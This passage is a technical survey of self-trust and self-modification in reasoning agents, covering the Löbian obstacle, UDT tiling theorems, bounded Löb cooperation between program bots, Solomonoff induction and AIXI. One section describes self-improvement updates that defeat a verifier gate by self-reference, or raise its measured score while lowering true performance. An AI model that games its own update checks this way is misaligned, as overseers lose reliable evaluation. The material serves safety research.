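The parent would not need line 3 if it worked out in advance what the successor would do and proved each of those actions safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rule this out with what they call the Vingean principle, which says that a parent should not need to know its successor's specific actions. Their reason is that a successor whose actions the parent could fully predict would be no smarter than the parent.

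Relaxing the rule doesn't help either. Suppose the agent may do b if T proves OK(b), where OK(b) is equivalent to "Safe(b), or □OK(b)". Then □OK(b) implies OK(b) by definition, which gives the parent its line 3. But T proves this implication for every act b, so by Löb's theorem T also proves OK(b) for every b. Like Henkin's sentence, OK(b) is provable because of its form. The rule therefore permits any act, including cutting the power to the hospital.

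### Successors with weaker theories

PA cannot prove that its own theorems are true, but a stronger theory can prove that they are. Let PA₁ be PA with extra axioms stating that whatever PA proves about any particular number or act is true. Let PA₂ add the same kind of axioms about PA₁. Three generations of agents could then use PA₂, PA₁ and PA, in that order.

1. The first agent uses PA₂ and considers a successor that uses PA₁. The extra axioms of PA₂ supply line 3, so the first agent can prove that everything its successor does will be safe, including any building that the successor does. It builds the successor.
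2. The second agent uses PA₁ and considers a successor that uses PA. The extra axioms of PA₁ supply line 3 again, and the second agent builds the third.
3. The third agent uses PA, which has no such axioms about itself. It can approve only successors whose theories are weaker than PA.

The drawback is that each generation can prove less than the one before. For each individual starting number, PA can prove that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0. It can't prove Goodstein's theorem, which says this is true for every starting number, but PA₁ can, by combining the individual results. If an act is safe only because Goodstein's theorem is true, the second agent can approve it but the third can't, no matter how fast it runs.

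Starting with a stronger theory only postpones the problem. Even an agent whose theory includes PA₁, PA₂, PA₃ and so on must choose a single PAₙ for its successor, and each later successor must then use a smaller n until n reaches 0.

### The constructions in the 2013 draft

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways for the generations to continue without getting weaker. One uses an endless series of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each with axioms stating that whatever the next one proves is true. In this simple form the series is inconsistent. T₀ can prove that raising every index in one of its own proofs by one gives a proof in T₁, so it can prove that its own theorems are true. By Löb's theorem, it then proves every statement, including false ones.

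To block this step, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff add to the axioms of Tₙ the condition that n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. PA can check this condition for any given n, but it can't prove it for all n. The series is then consistent, but T₀ proves that the condition fails for some n, because otherwise the old contradiction would return. An agent that uses T₀ therefore concludes that ZFC is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes. Proof-based agents with false axioms can be exploited.

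The other construction, *parametric polymorphism*, uses a single theory, PAκ. This theory adds to PA a new symbol κ for an unspecified natural number and, for every sentence φ, the axiom "if κ > 0 and PAκ proves φ, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ".

These axioms are consistent because they are true for every value of κ. The proof is by induction. If κ is 0, the axioms are true because their condition fails. If they are true when κ is n, then everything PAκ proves is also true when κ is n, which is what the axioms require when κ is n + 1.

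The agent's rule also changes to allow b only if PAκ proves that b is safe for the next κ steps. The parent can now approve building a successor if doing so takes one harmless step.

1. If κ is 0, there are no steps to check.
2. If κ is more than 0, the successor does b only if PAκ proves that b is safe for κ steps. By the new axiom, b is in fact safe for κ − 1 steps.
3. With the step spent on building, that makes κ steps.

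The successor can use the same proof to approve another agent like itself, so the design tiles. Since the theorems of PAκ are true for every value of κ, the acts the agent approves are safe for any number of steps. Löb's theorem doesn't interfere, because for a sentence φ that doesn't mention κ, PAκ proves only "if κ > 0, then □φ → φ", and it can't prove that κ > 0.

That also weakens the construction, because when the successor reports a proof of an ordinary theorem, the parent can conclude only that if κ > 0, then the theorem is true. It is also unclear what κ would mean to an agent that used it. The argument above also depends on a goal that one can count off in steps. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented both constructions as technical demonstrations, not as designs for a real agent.

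### Logics that avoid Löb's theorem

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) tries to keep line 3 and give up one of the laws behind Löb's theorem. The paper uses the logic of knowledge, where □φ means "the agent knows φ". The standard systems assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and most also imply that an agent that knows φ knows that it knows φ, which corresponds to internal verification. If the language also contains sentences such as "if I know this sentence, then φ", Löb's theorem can be proved and the agent knows everything, including contradictions.

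Ahrenbach proposes two logics without the second law. One replaces it with the weaker requirement that an agent believes φ only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows φ. Dropping the second law seems to lose little, since people are often unsure whether they know something.

However, both logics keep the laws that whatever the agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem, and these two laws are enough to produce a contradiction. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know λ".

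1. If the agent knew λ, then λ would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know λ.
2. Line 1 is equivalent to λ, so λ is a theorem.
3. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows λ, which contradicts line 1.

This is the knower paradox, which philosophers have discussed since the 1960s, and its derivation does not use the law that Ahrenbach removes. Excluding sentences like λ from the language would avoid the paradox, but Ahrenbach rejects this because people and advanced artificial agents can both consider such sentences. The two logics therefore block Löb's theorem but do not give a reflective agent a consistent way to trust its own conclusions.

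### Does the obstacle matter to an agent that doesn't need proofs?

Soon after the 2013 draft, a critic who worked on program verification objected that people routinely prove facts about programs and predict their own behaviour fairly well. An agent that writes its own successor can choose one that is easy to verify. For example, to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one, it only has to show that both return the same list.

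MIRI's side replied that the obstacle is unrelated to the difficulty of verifying arbitrary programs. Verification tools usually analyze a particular piece of code, for instance by showing that a counter decreases until a loop ends. Nobody can do this for a distant descendant whose design is still unknown. One instead has to argue that each generation approves only safe successors, and that argument fails at line 3.

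I think each side correctly answered a different question. The sorting example avoids the obstacle because the agent compares the new program with the old one and doesn't have to prove that either is safe. This works for improvements that leave the agent's choices unchanged, but not for a successor that is valuable because it will make better choices.

The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the obstacle may disappear for agents that reason with probabilities. His post *Probabilistic Löb theorem* (2013) replaces "φ is provable" with "φ has a probability of at least 1 − ε". Errors then add up, as they do in the probabilistic version of Payor's lemma, and block the usual proof of Löb's theorem. When one reader asked whether some other proof might still work, another answered that Paul Christiano and colleagues had shown that a probability assignment with nearly accurate beliefs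 about itself exists, and that any such assignment violates the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem.

This removes a reason to think that self-trust is impossible, but it doesn't show that any agent has it. Yudkowsky had made the same point a month earlier in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, which announced the result by Christiano and colleagues. He wrote that researchers still needed a version that a program could compute and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it.

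### Tiling for agents that maximize expected utility

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that Armstrong proved no positive tiling result, and offers several that it describes as mathematical sketches. Its agents choose whatever has the highest expected utility, so they need no proof that an act is safe. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A design tiles if the agent at earlier times trusts itself at later times.

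The results concern updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it saw anything. In the standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Under most decision theories, you should keep your money once the coin has landed heads. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so an agent that follows one of those theories would want to rewire itself to pay. A UDT agent pays anyway, so it has no reason to rewire itself.

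The simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory that chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. The theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that only the agent's outward behaviour affects its utility. For every plan that involves self-modification, there is another in which the agent only pretends to modify itself and then behaves as the modified agent would. Both plans have the same utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has fixed all its choices in advance has no later decisions to trust.

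UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, which is more realistic but can leave its choices uncoordinated. Suppose an agent will choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and otherwise nothing. If it expects to choose red on the other occasion, it chooses red now, so it would gain by rewiring itself to choose green both times.

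A second theorem rules out these failures by assuming that every part of a better plan also looks better when the agent considers it alone. Under this assumption, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues call the assumption bold and unjustifiable, since it comes close to assuming that the agent trusts its own decisions.

In their third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision rule. Suppose the agent can rewire itself in the morning to take a particular action in the evening. Each self-modification can change only one other response and cannot force further self-modifications. The table gives the argument that rewiring is never strictly better.

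| Step | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|
| Rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and then doing that thing in the evening anyway. | Fairness, applied to single acts |
| So rewiring is worth at most as much as the best pair of morning and evening acts in which the morning act modifies nothing. | None |
| The agent expects to do at least as well if the evening act is "whatever belongs to the best pair" as it would if it knew which act that was. | Faith in its own maximizing |
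| The evening act from the best pair is the one that the agent's usual rule would choose. | No coordination failures between pairs of acts |
| The agent is certain that it will follow its usual rule in the evening, so it loses nothing by leaving itself alone. | Knowledge of its own decision procedure |

This agent doesn't need to know what it will do in the evening, so the theorem respects the Vingean principle. But the third step requires the agent to know, or overestimate, how good its choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and call it almost a violation of the principle. For the proof to work, the agent must also be able to assign expectations to its own expectations. Demski and colleagues leave open how an agent with limited computing power could do this.

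All three theorems rule out only a strict preference for self-modification, so an agent could still modify itself when it is indifferent. They also show only that the decision rule persists, and a UDT agent with harmful goals would keep its rule too. Still, they are the positive results that Armstrong's observation lacked, and their assumptions are explicit enough for others to try to weaken.

Demski has since said he has lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling, because he thinks results about probabilistic agents can be strong enough and rely on methods that are less suspicious. He also thinks it is better to prove safety properties of a whole system than to require a proof for every action.

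A reader suggested to Demski that full self-trust might not be needed. Designers could keep a fixed meta-level, a part of the learning algorithm that never changes, and let everything beneath it become very capable. This would remove the obstacle for the fixed part, since no agent would have to approve a replacement for it. Demski replied that if nobody understands the algorithms the system learns, nobody can rule out that some of them are in effect agents with their own preferences about self-improvement. The suggestion therefore depends on designers being able to keep the meta-level unchanged even if a learned algorithm would prefer to change it.

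### Updates that must pass a verifier

One possible fixed part is a verifier that accepts or rejects each proposed update. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no verifier that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject every other possible update. Like the agent that defeats every predictor, an update can run the verifier on itself and perform badly if and only if the verifier accepts it.

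Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem. They go further and show that no program can always find an improvement in a list of proposals that contains at least one, even if the program can read the code that generates the list.

Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help. If the gate always finishes and is wrong with probability at most 1/3, another program could go through every possible sequence of tosses and calculate how likely the gate is to accept. That program could then act as a perfect gate, which cannot exist. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad update harder to find, but the update still exists.

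A gate that accepts only proved improvements, like the Gödel machine's, avoids bad updates but misses some good ones. Moser and colleagues show that in their setting it misses infinitely many. A program can list all the updates that the gate accepts. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding those to the list would give a program that lists all the real improvements, and no such program exists.

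These limits apply to a gate that must handle every possible update, including ones written to defeat it. The Löbian obstacle, by contrast, can stop an agent from approving even a single safe successor that it designed itself.

The impossibility no longer holds if the gate tests a limited number of proposals and gives each one a time limit. The gate can then run them all and pick one that scores higher within the limit. An update that calls the gate on itself will exceed the limit and fail.

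But a program that fails a task within a time limit might solve it with more time. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that each raise the score the gate measures and lower the true score. With ten tasks, the first program solves all ten, but too slowly for the gate's time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes the program solve one more task quickly and stop solving another. After five updates, the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen from 10 to 5. The example involves no self-reference and no attempt to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss if the slow solutions had time to finish.

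## What survives when proofs must be short?

FairBot searches for a proof without any limit, so against DefectBot it would search forever and never move. Provability logic describes what FairBot would do if it could finish an infinite search, which no real program can do.

A real program has to act by some deadline, so FairBotₖ defects if it finds no proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates. The limit can change the outcome of a match. Critch and colleagues give the example of CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

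### What a failed search shows

In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) measures proof length in characters rather than lines, because a three-line proof could contain a line too long for any computer to store. In the language of arithmetic, □ₖφ means that some number codes a proof of φ with at most k characters.

Only finitely many strings have length at most k, so for any particular φ and k, PA can prove □ₖφ if it is true and refute it if it is false, though the refutation may be very long. Without the length limit, PA often can't refute □φ when it is false.

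A program from Duclaux and colleagues shows why. When AntiBot plays its own copy, it searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Let φ be "AntiBot defects against its copy". If φ had a proof that short, AntiBot would find it and cooperate, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, the search fails and AntiBot defects. It is easy to confuse three claims about this search:

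- **φ has no proof of at most k symbols.** This is true.
- **The negation of φ has a proof of at most k symbols.** This is false, because φ is true and a sound theory never refutes a true sentence.
- **PA proves that φ has no proof of at most k symbols.** This is true, but the proof is too long for AntiBot to find. A few more lines would turn it into a proof of φ, so it must itself have almost k symbols or more.

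If a program reaches its limit without finding a proof, this shows only that no short proof exists. Another program may need a higher limit than the first to predict this failure.

### Extra axioms can make proofs much shorter

Besides raising k, we can find more proofs by adding an axiom. Gödel announced in 1936 that moving to a stronger system of arithmetic can greatly shorten some proofs. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem provable in both systems has a proof of some length n in the stronger system but no proof of length f(n) or less in the weaker one.

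Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski gave a short, general argument in 1971. It shows that adding to PA any sentence φ that PA doesn't prove has this effect.

1. Suppose there were a computable f such that whenever PA plus φ proves a theorem of PA in n symbols, PA proves it in at most f(n).
2. For any sentence χ, PA plus φ has a short proof of "φ or χ", which simply states φ and then weakens it.
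3. We could then find out whether PA proves "φ or χ" by checking every string up to a length that we can calculate.
4. PA proves "φ or χ" exactly when PA plus "not φ" proves χ. So we would have an algorithm that decides what PA plus "not φ" proves.
5. PA plus "not φ" is consistent, because PA doesn't prove φ. But no algorithm can decide what a consistent extension of PA proves, so f cannot exist.

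For bounded agents, a higher limit can therefore be a poor substitute for a better axiom. An agent that uses PA plus Con may quickly prove facts that an agent using only PA could prove only with an impossibly high limit. However, the argument doesn't require φ to be true. False axioms also shorten proofs, but they make an agent exploitable.

### Consistency up to a given length

By Gödel's second theorem, if PA is consistent, it can't prove that none of its proofs ends in a contradiction. But for any given n, it can prove "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction", since this takes only a finite check. A proof that goes through all the strings one by one is exponentially long in n, but Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that there is one whose length is polynomial in n.

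The shorter proof uses the fact that a proof of n symbols contains no sentence longer than n symbols. PA can define truth for sentences up to a given length, though not for all of its sentences. It can then prove that the axioms up to that length are true and that the rules of inference derive only true sentences from true ones. Since 0 = 1 is false, no proof of that length ends in 0 = 1.

This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because PA proves each case separately and can't combine the infinitely many proofs into one. The proofs also have to get longer as n grows. Duclaux and colleagues cite a lower bound of n^ε symbols, for some constant ε greater than 0, found by Harvey Friedman in 1979 and by Pudlák in 1986.

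Gödel's second theorem for PA follows from the lower bound. If PA could prove its own consistency, it could prove each case by filling in a value of n. Since n takes only about log n symbols in binary, these proofs would grow like log n. This contradicts the lower bound, because n^ε eventually exceeds any multiple of log n for every ε > 0.

### Löb's theorem with a limit on length

Löb's theorem fails if we replace □ with □ₖ for one fixed k. PA can refute □ₖ(0 = 1), so it proves "if □ₖ(0 = 1), then 0 = 1". If the theorem held for □ₖ, PA would then prove 0 = 1.

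Critch avoids this problem by requiring a single proof that covers every k. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k. If PA proves "for every k, if □ₖp(k), then p(k)", then there is a threshold k̂ such that PA proves "for every k above k̂, p(k)". When p(k) is 0 = 1, the hypothesis amounts to Con, which PA can't prove if PA is consistent.

The theorem assumes that the proof system can represent every computable function and can write a number k in about log k symbols. Standard PA doesn't do the second, since it writes five as a zero with five marks. The theorem also assumes that proofs may introduce abbreviations, so that a long expression has to be written out only once.

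The theorem also depends on how long a proof must be to verify another proof. Let E(n) be a length sufficient for PA to prove "φ has a proof of at most n characters" whenever that is true. Critch requires E(c log k) to grow more slowly than k for every constant c.

The proof follows the earlier proof of Löb's theorem but keeps track of proof lengths. It uses a second limit, g(k), which is much smaller than k but larger than any fixed multiple of log k when k is large.

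1. By a version of the diagonal lemma, there is a formula ψ such that, for every k, PA proves that ψ(k) is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g characters, then p(k)".
2. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof that short. Combining it with line 1 gives a proof of "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g characters, then p(k)". This adds a number of characters proportional to log k.
3. With at most E(g) characters, PA can also prove that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g characters.
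4. Together, lines 2 and 3 give a proof of p(k). If k is large, this proof has fewer than k characters, so p(k) follows from the theorem's hypothesis.
5. So for every large k, if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g characters, then p(k). By line 1, this is equivalent to ψ(k).
6. PA has now proved ψ(k) for all large k in a single proof of fixed length. Filling in a particular k adds only a multiple of log k characters, so for large k the result fits within g characters.
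7. By lines 5 and 6, p(k) is true for every large k.

To apply this to two copies of FairBotₖ, let p(k) be "FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. PA can prove this implication for every k at once from the program's definition. By the theorem, PA then proves p(k) for every k above some threshold, so the two copies cooperate for those k.

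Most people expect each program to wait for the other until both searches run out. Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95% predicted defection.

The two programs can differ in their code and their limits. Proofs about a longer opponent are longer because they have to mention its code, so Critch considers programs whose limits increase with the length of the opponent's code. If the increase is large enough, any two such programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof of the other's cooperation will cooperate with each other once both of their basic limits are high enough.

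The result also holds when the programs' choices are partly random. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. When two copies meet and the limit is high enough, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 when q is 0.95.

### How large must k be?

Critch proved that a threshold exists but didn't calculate it. The main unknown was E. In the 2016 paper, Critch argued that it "seems reasonable to expect" E to grow in proportion to the length of the proof. After the journal version appeared in 2019, Critch and colleagues assumed that it does.

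Duclaux and colleagues replace the assumption with a proof that, for a specific proof system, E grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This bound is enough for the argument because line 3 verifies only a proof of at most g characters, and g can be a small power of log k. Any polynomial in log k eventually falls below k.

"Eventually" can mean only for very large k. Suppose E(n) is n¹⁶ and every constant in the argument is 1. Line 4 then requires (log₂ k)¹⁶ to be less than k. Apart from trivially small values, this first happens when k is about 3 × 10³². The real threshold may be far lower, since this calculation shows only where one argument starts to work.

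The search can also be short when the limit is high. Once k is above the threshold, the length of the proof that the programs need is a constant plus a multiple of log k characters, and the programs can try the strings in any order. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. They have to try every string within the limit only when no proof exists.

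Levine poses the general question as an open problem: given a proof of □φ → φ with k symbols, how many symbols might the shortest proof of φ need? In the eleven-line proof of Löb's theorem, much of the length comes from line 10, where PA verifies a proof that contains the whole proof of □φ → φ. A programmer could use a polynomial bound with explicit constants to decide how high to set the limit on proof length.

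Levine also asks for an explicit threshold for two copies of FairBotₖ, obtained from a "repaired cooperation argument" once someone has established the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires. These phrases most naturally refer to the comparisons of length in lines 4 and 6. Those lines are part of a proof in PA, so PA itself must be able to prove that k eventually exceeds the other lengths. A repaired argument would include that proof. With a known polynomial for E, the comparison is elementary arithmetic, but one still has to work out the constants. As a first experiment, Levine suggests running bounded searches in a weak proof system and recording the smallest k at which two given programs cooperate.

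### A version checked by computer

Arguments that track lengths like this are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues formalised theirs in Lean 4, a language whose software checks every step of a proof. The result has about 159,000 lines, of which about 96,000 establish the polynomial bound. AI systems wrote most of the code, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to be proved. Since Lean verifies the proofs, a sceptical reader mainly has to check that ten basic definitions mean what they should.

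According to Duclaux and colleagues, the closest earlier work is a 2026 Lean library by A. M. Berns. It formalizes the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues using unbounded provability, so it does not model proof length.

Duclaux and colleagues use a proof system called S, which is PA with two extra symbols, one for "cooperate" and one for "defect". S also adds an axiom that one of these symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

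This design settled a question that Critch and colleagues left open. They conjectured that FairBotₖ defects against a CupodBot with the same limit, while CupodBot cooperates. Swapping cooperation and defection turns either program into the other, which suggests that they make opposite moves. But a proof checker may treat the two moves differently, for example if proofs about one are slightly longer.

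In S, swapping the two symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Sentences in S must also refer to programs in a way that changes correctly under the swap, since an ordinary code number would stay the same. Duclaux and colleagues construct suitable names for the programs and then argue as follows.

1. Swapping the moves in both programs swaps the moves they make.
2. The swap also turns FairBotₖ into CupodBot and CupodBot into FairBotₖ, so the match is the same as before with the players' positions exchanged.
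3. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves.
4. FairBotₖ never cooperates with a program that defects against it. So FairBotₖ defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every k, but only for S or another proof system with the same symmetry.

### When "if" makes a program defect

Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in an example from Critch and colleagues, who state that a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. The claim seems obvious because CooperateBot never defects.

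DIMCID defects against every opponent once its proof-length limit k is high enough. Its condition for defecting, "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", uses "if" in the purely logical sense, so it is equivalent to "either I defect, or my opponent defects". A few more lines would therefore turn a proof that DIMCID defects into a proof of this condition. So DIMCID defects if there is a short enough proof that it does, whatever the opponent does. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then shows that DIMCID defects for every large k.

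DIMCID's designer presumably wanted it to consider what would happen if it cooperated. The formula doesn't express this, because it is true of any program that defects.

### Where the bounded agents remain unsettled

For unbounded modal agents, the provability logic GL gives the result of every match by a routine calculation. Nobody has an equivalent for bounded agents, and Critch and colleagues list a version of GL that tracks proof lengths among their open problems. Duclaux and colleagues instead worked through the 78 possible pairings of twelve programs, including each program with its own copy, and settled 69 of them. The results of the other nine depend on whether certain proofs that a search fails are short enough, a question they trace back to proofs of consistency up to a given length.

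A bounded version of PrudentBot faces the same difficulty. The original PrudentBot uses PA plus Con to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues define a version that runs both tests in S with the same length limit, k. To cooperate with its copy, it must prove within k symbols that a search of length k fails. If it could, S would also have a proof, about k symbols long, that no contradiction of roughly that length exists. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that settles whether such short proofs exist. If the bounded PrudentBot can't find the proof it needs, it ends up in mutual defection with both its copy and FairBotₖ.

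One possible remedy, based on Pudlák's polynomial bound, is to give the DefectBot test a higher limit than the cooperation test. If the higher limit is a suitable polynomial in k, a proof that the shorter search fails should fit within it. PrudentBot could then prove that its copy defects against DefectBot, without needing Con as an extra axiom.

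## What do Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction contribute?

FairBot and its relatives can read their opponent's source code, but an agent in an unknown environment must guess what process produced its observations so far, with only those observations to go on. Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction both approach this problem through the lengths of the programs that could have produced the observations.

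### The shortest program

The twenty-character line of Python `print('01' * 500000)` prints a million-bit string, 01 repeated half a million times. To print a string that records a million coin tosses, we would almost certainly need a program that contains nearly the whole string.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁷ programs are shorter than n − 7 bits, so they can output fewer than one in 128 of the 2ⁿ strings of length n.

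The Kolmogorov complexity of a string depends on the programming language, but by the *invariance theorem*, switching languages changes it by at most a constant. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) gives a short proof. Let v be an interpreter for language V, written in language U. If y is the shortest V program for a string x, then v followed by y is a U program for x. So the complexity of x in U is at most its complexity in V plus the length of v, which is the same for every x. The same argument works in the other direction.

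The constant can be too large to ignore. An interpreter of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a string of a million random bits, but it is far larger than any difference in complexity between two twenty-bit strings. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) points out that if we fix the string first and choose the two languages afterwards, the string's complexities in those languages can differ by any amount. For example, we could design a language in which a one-bit program prints our million random bits.

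### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, we could write a second program that uses it to go through all strings in order and output the first one whose shortest program is longer than n bits. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) counts the length of this second program as a fixed part plus about 2 log₂ n + 1 bits to state n. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is 20,000, the total is about 10,030 bits. So a program of about 10,030 bits outputs a string whose shortest program is longer than 20,000 bits, which is a contradiction. The argument formalizes Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under eleven words" defines that integer in ten words.

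We can still approximate the complexity of a string from above. We run all programs side by side and record the length of the shortest one that has output the string so far. The estimate eventually reaches the right value, but we can't tell when, because some shorter program may still be running.

Gregory Chaitin turned the argument into a version of Gödel's first theorem. His program searches PA's proofs for a sentence of the form "x has complexity greater than n" and outputs that x. For a large enough n, this program is again shorter than n bits. If PA proved such a sentence, the program would output some x, so x would have complexity below n. PA could also prove this from the steps of the program's run, so PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, there is a number L such that PA never proves that a specific string has complexity greater than L.

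Shen estimates that L is at most about 100,000 for most natural choices of theory and programming language. A string of a million coin tosses is almost certainly more complex than that, but neither PA nor set theory can prove that it is. The theorem gives an unprovable truth for all but finitely many strings, whereas Gödel's proof constructs a single sentence. However, *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) notes that no algorithm can take a theory and return a string for which the corresponding sentence is certain to be both true and unprovable.

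Chaitin also held that a theory's own complexity measures its power. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) lists several critics of this reading. One difficulty is that L depends on the programming language as well as on the theory.

### Predicting with a mixture of programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence by considering every program that could be producing it. His prior probability for a string x is

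M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum counts only the part of each program that the machine has read by the time it has output x. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, describes M(x) as the probability that a universal computer outputs something beginning with x when its program consists of fair coin flips. The flips produce a given ten-bit program with probability 1/1024 and a given twenty-bit program with probability about one in a million. To predict the next bit after x, we compare M(x0) with M(x1).

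For example, suppose a mixture contains three hypotheses about a sequence of bits: it is all ones (starting weight 1/2), it alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 (weight 1/4), or it comes from a fair coin (weight 1/4). Suppose also that the sequence in fact alternates. After each bit, we multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that bit, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.

| Bits seen | All ones | Alternating | Fair coin | Next bit | Mixture's probability for it |
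|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| 1 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 0 | 5/14 ≈ 0.357 |
| 10 | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 1 | 9/10 = 0.9 |
| 101 | 0 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 0 | 17/18 ≈ 0.944 |
| 1010 | 0 | 16/17 | 1/17 | 1 | 33/34 ≈ 0.971 |

The mixture predicts the second bit badly, because "all ones" started with the most weight, and then recovers quickly. Multiplying the probabilities in the last column gives the mixture's probability for the whole sequence so far. This never falls below 1/4, because the alternating hypothesis alone contributes its full starting weight. If p is the probability given to the bit that occurs, the error 1 − p is at most ln(1/p), so the errors never add up to more than ln 4, or about 1.39. Here they add up to about 0.98, however long the sequence runs.

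The same reasoning works for Solomonoff's mixture, in which a source with a k-bit program starts with a weight of roughly 2⁻ᵏ. If the source is deterministic, the errors add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. Solomonoff proved a bound for random sources in 1978. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states it in terms of the squared difference between Solomonoff's probability and the true one at each step. The expected sum of these squares is at most (k ln 2)/2 plus a constant. If k is 1,000 and we ignore the constant, Solomonoff's probability is wrong by more than 0.1 on fewer than 35,000 bits on average, even in an endless sequence.

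### What the bound assumes

Above all, the bound assumes that the true source is one of the hypotheses, a condition called *realizability*. Suppose the sequence in the example had been 100100100…. The second bit rules out "all ones" and the third rules out "alternating", which leaves only the fair coin. The mixture then gives every later bit a probability of 1/2, even though the sequence keeps repeating an obvious pattern.

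Solomonoff's class is far larger, since it includes every source whose probabilities a program can compute. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes the assumption that the source is in this class as minimal. Sterkenburg replies that the assumption still restricts what the world can be like, and that this restriction is hard to evaluate.

The bound for random sources also holds only on average. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* notes that future losses are therefore small for most histories, but not all.

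Finally, the predictor is uncomputable, so nobody can run it. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. His argument resembles the one about the agent that defeats every predictor. For any computable predictor, one can build a computable sequence that defeats it by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2.

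### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, introduced in 2000, adds actions to Solomonoff's predictor. At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. If it plans up to step m, its next action is

argmax[aₜ] Σ[eₜ] max[aₜ₊₁] Σ[eₜ₊₁] … max[aₘ] Σ[eₘ] (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

In words, the agent considers each action it could take now, every percept that might follow, the best action after that, and so on to step m. It weights the total reward of each possible future by that future's probability and chooses the action with the highest weighted total. The probabilities come from ξ, the sum of 2^(−length of q) over all programs q that output the percepts e₁…eₘ when given the actions a₁…aₘ.

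The programs q describe only the environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention that the agent is often compared to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him.

### When the environment contains the agent

An embedded agent is part of its environment, so a correct hypothesis about the environment would have to include the agent. AIXI has no such hypothesis. Its hypotheses cover only environments that a program can generate, perhaps with the help of random bits, but AIXI chooses its actions by summing over all programs, which no program can do. A world that contains AIXI is therefore uncomputable and gets no weight in the mixture, so the error bound doesn't apply.

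Replacing AIXI with a computable approximation doesn't solve the problem. The world that contains the approximation may be computable, but by Putnam's argument the approximation can't learn a world that runs a copy of it and does the opposite of what the copy predicts.

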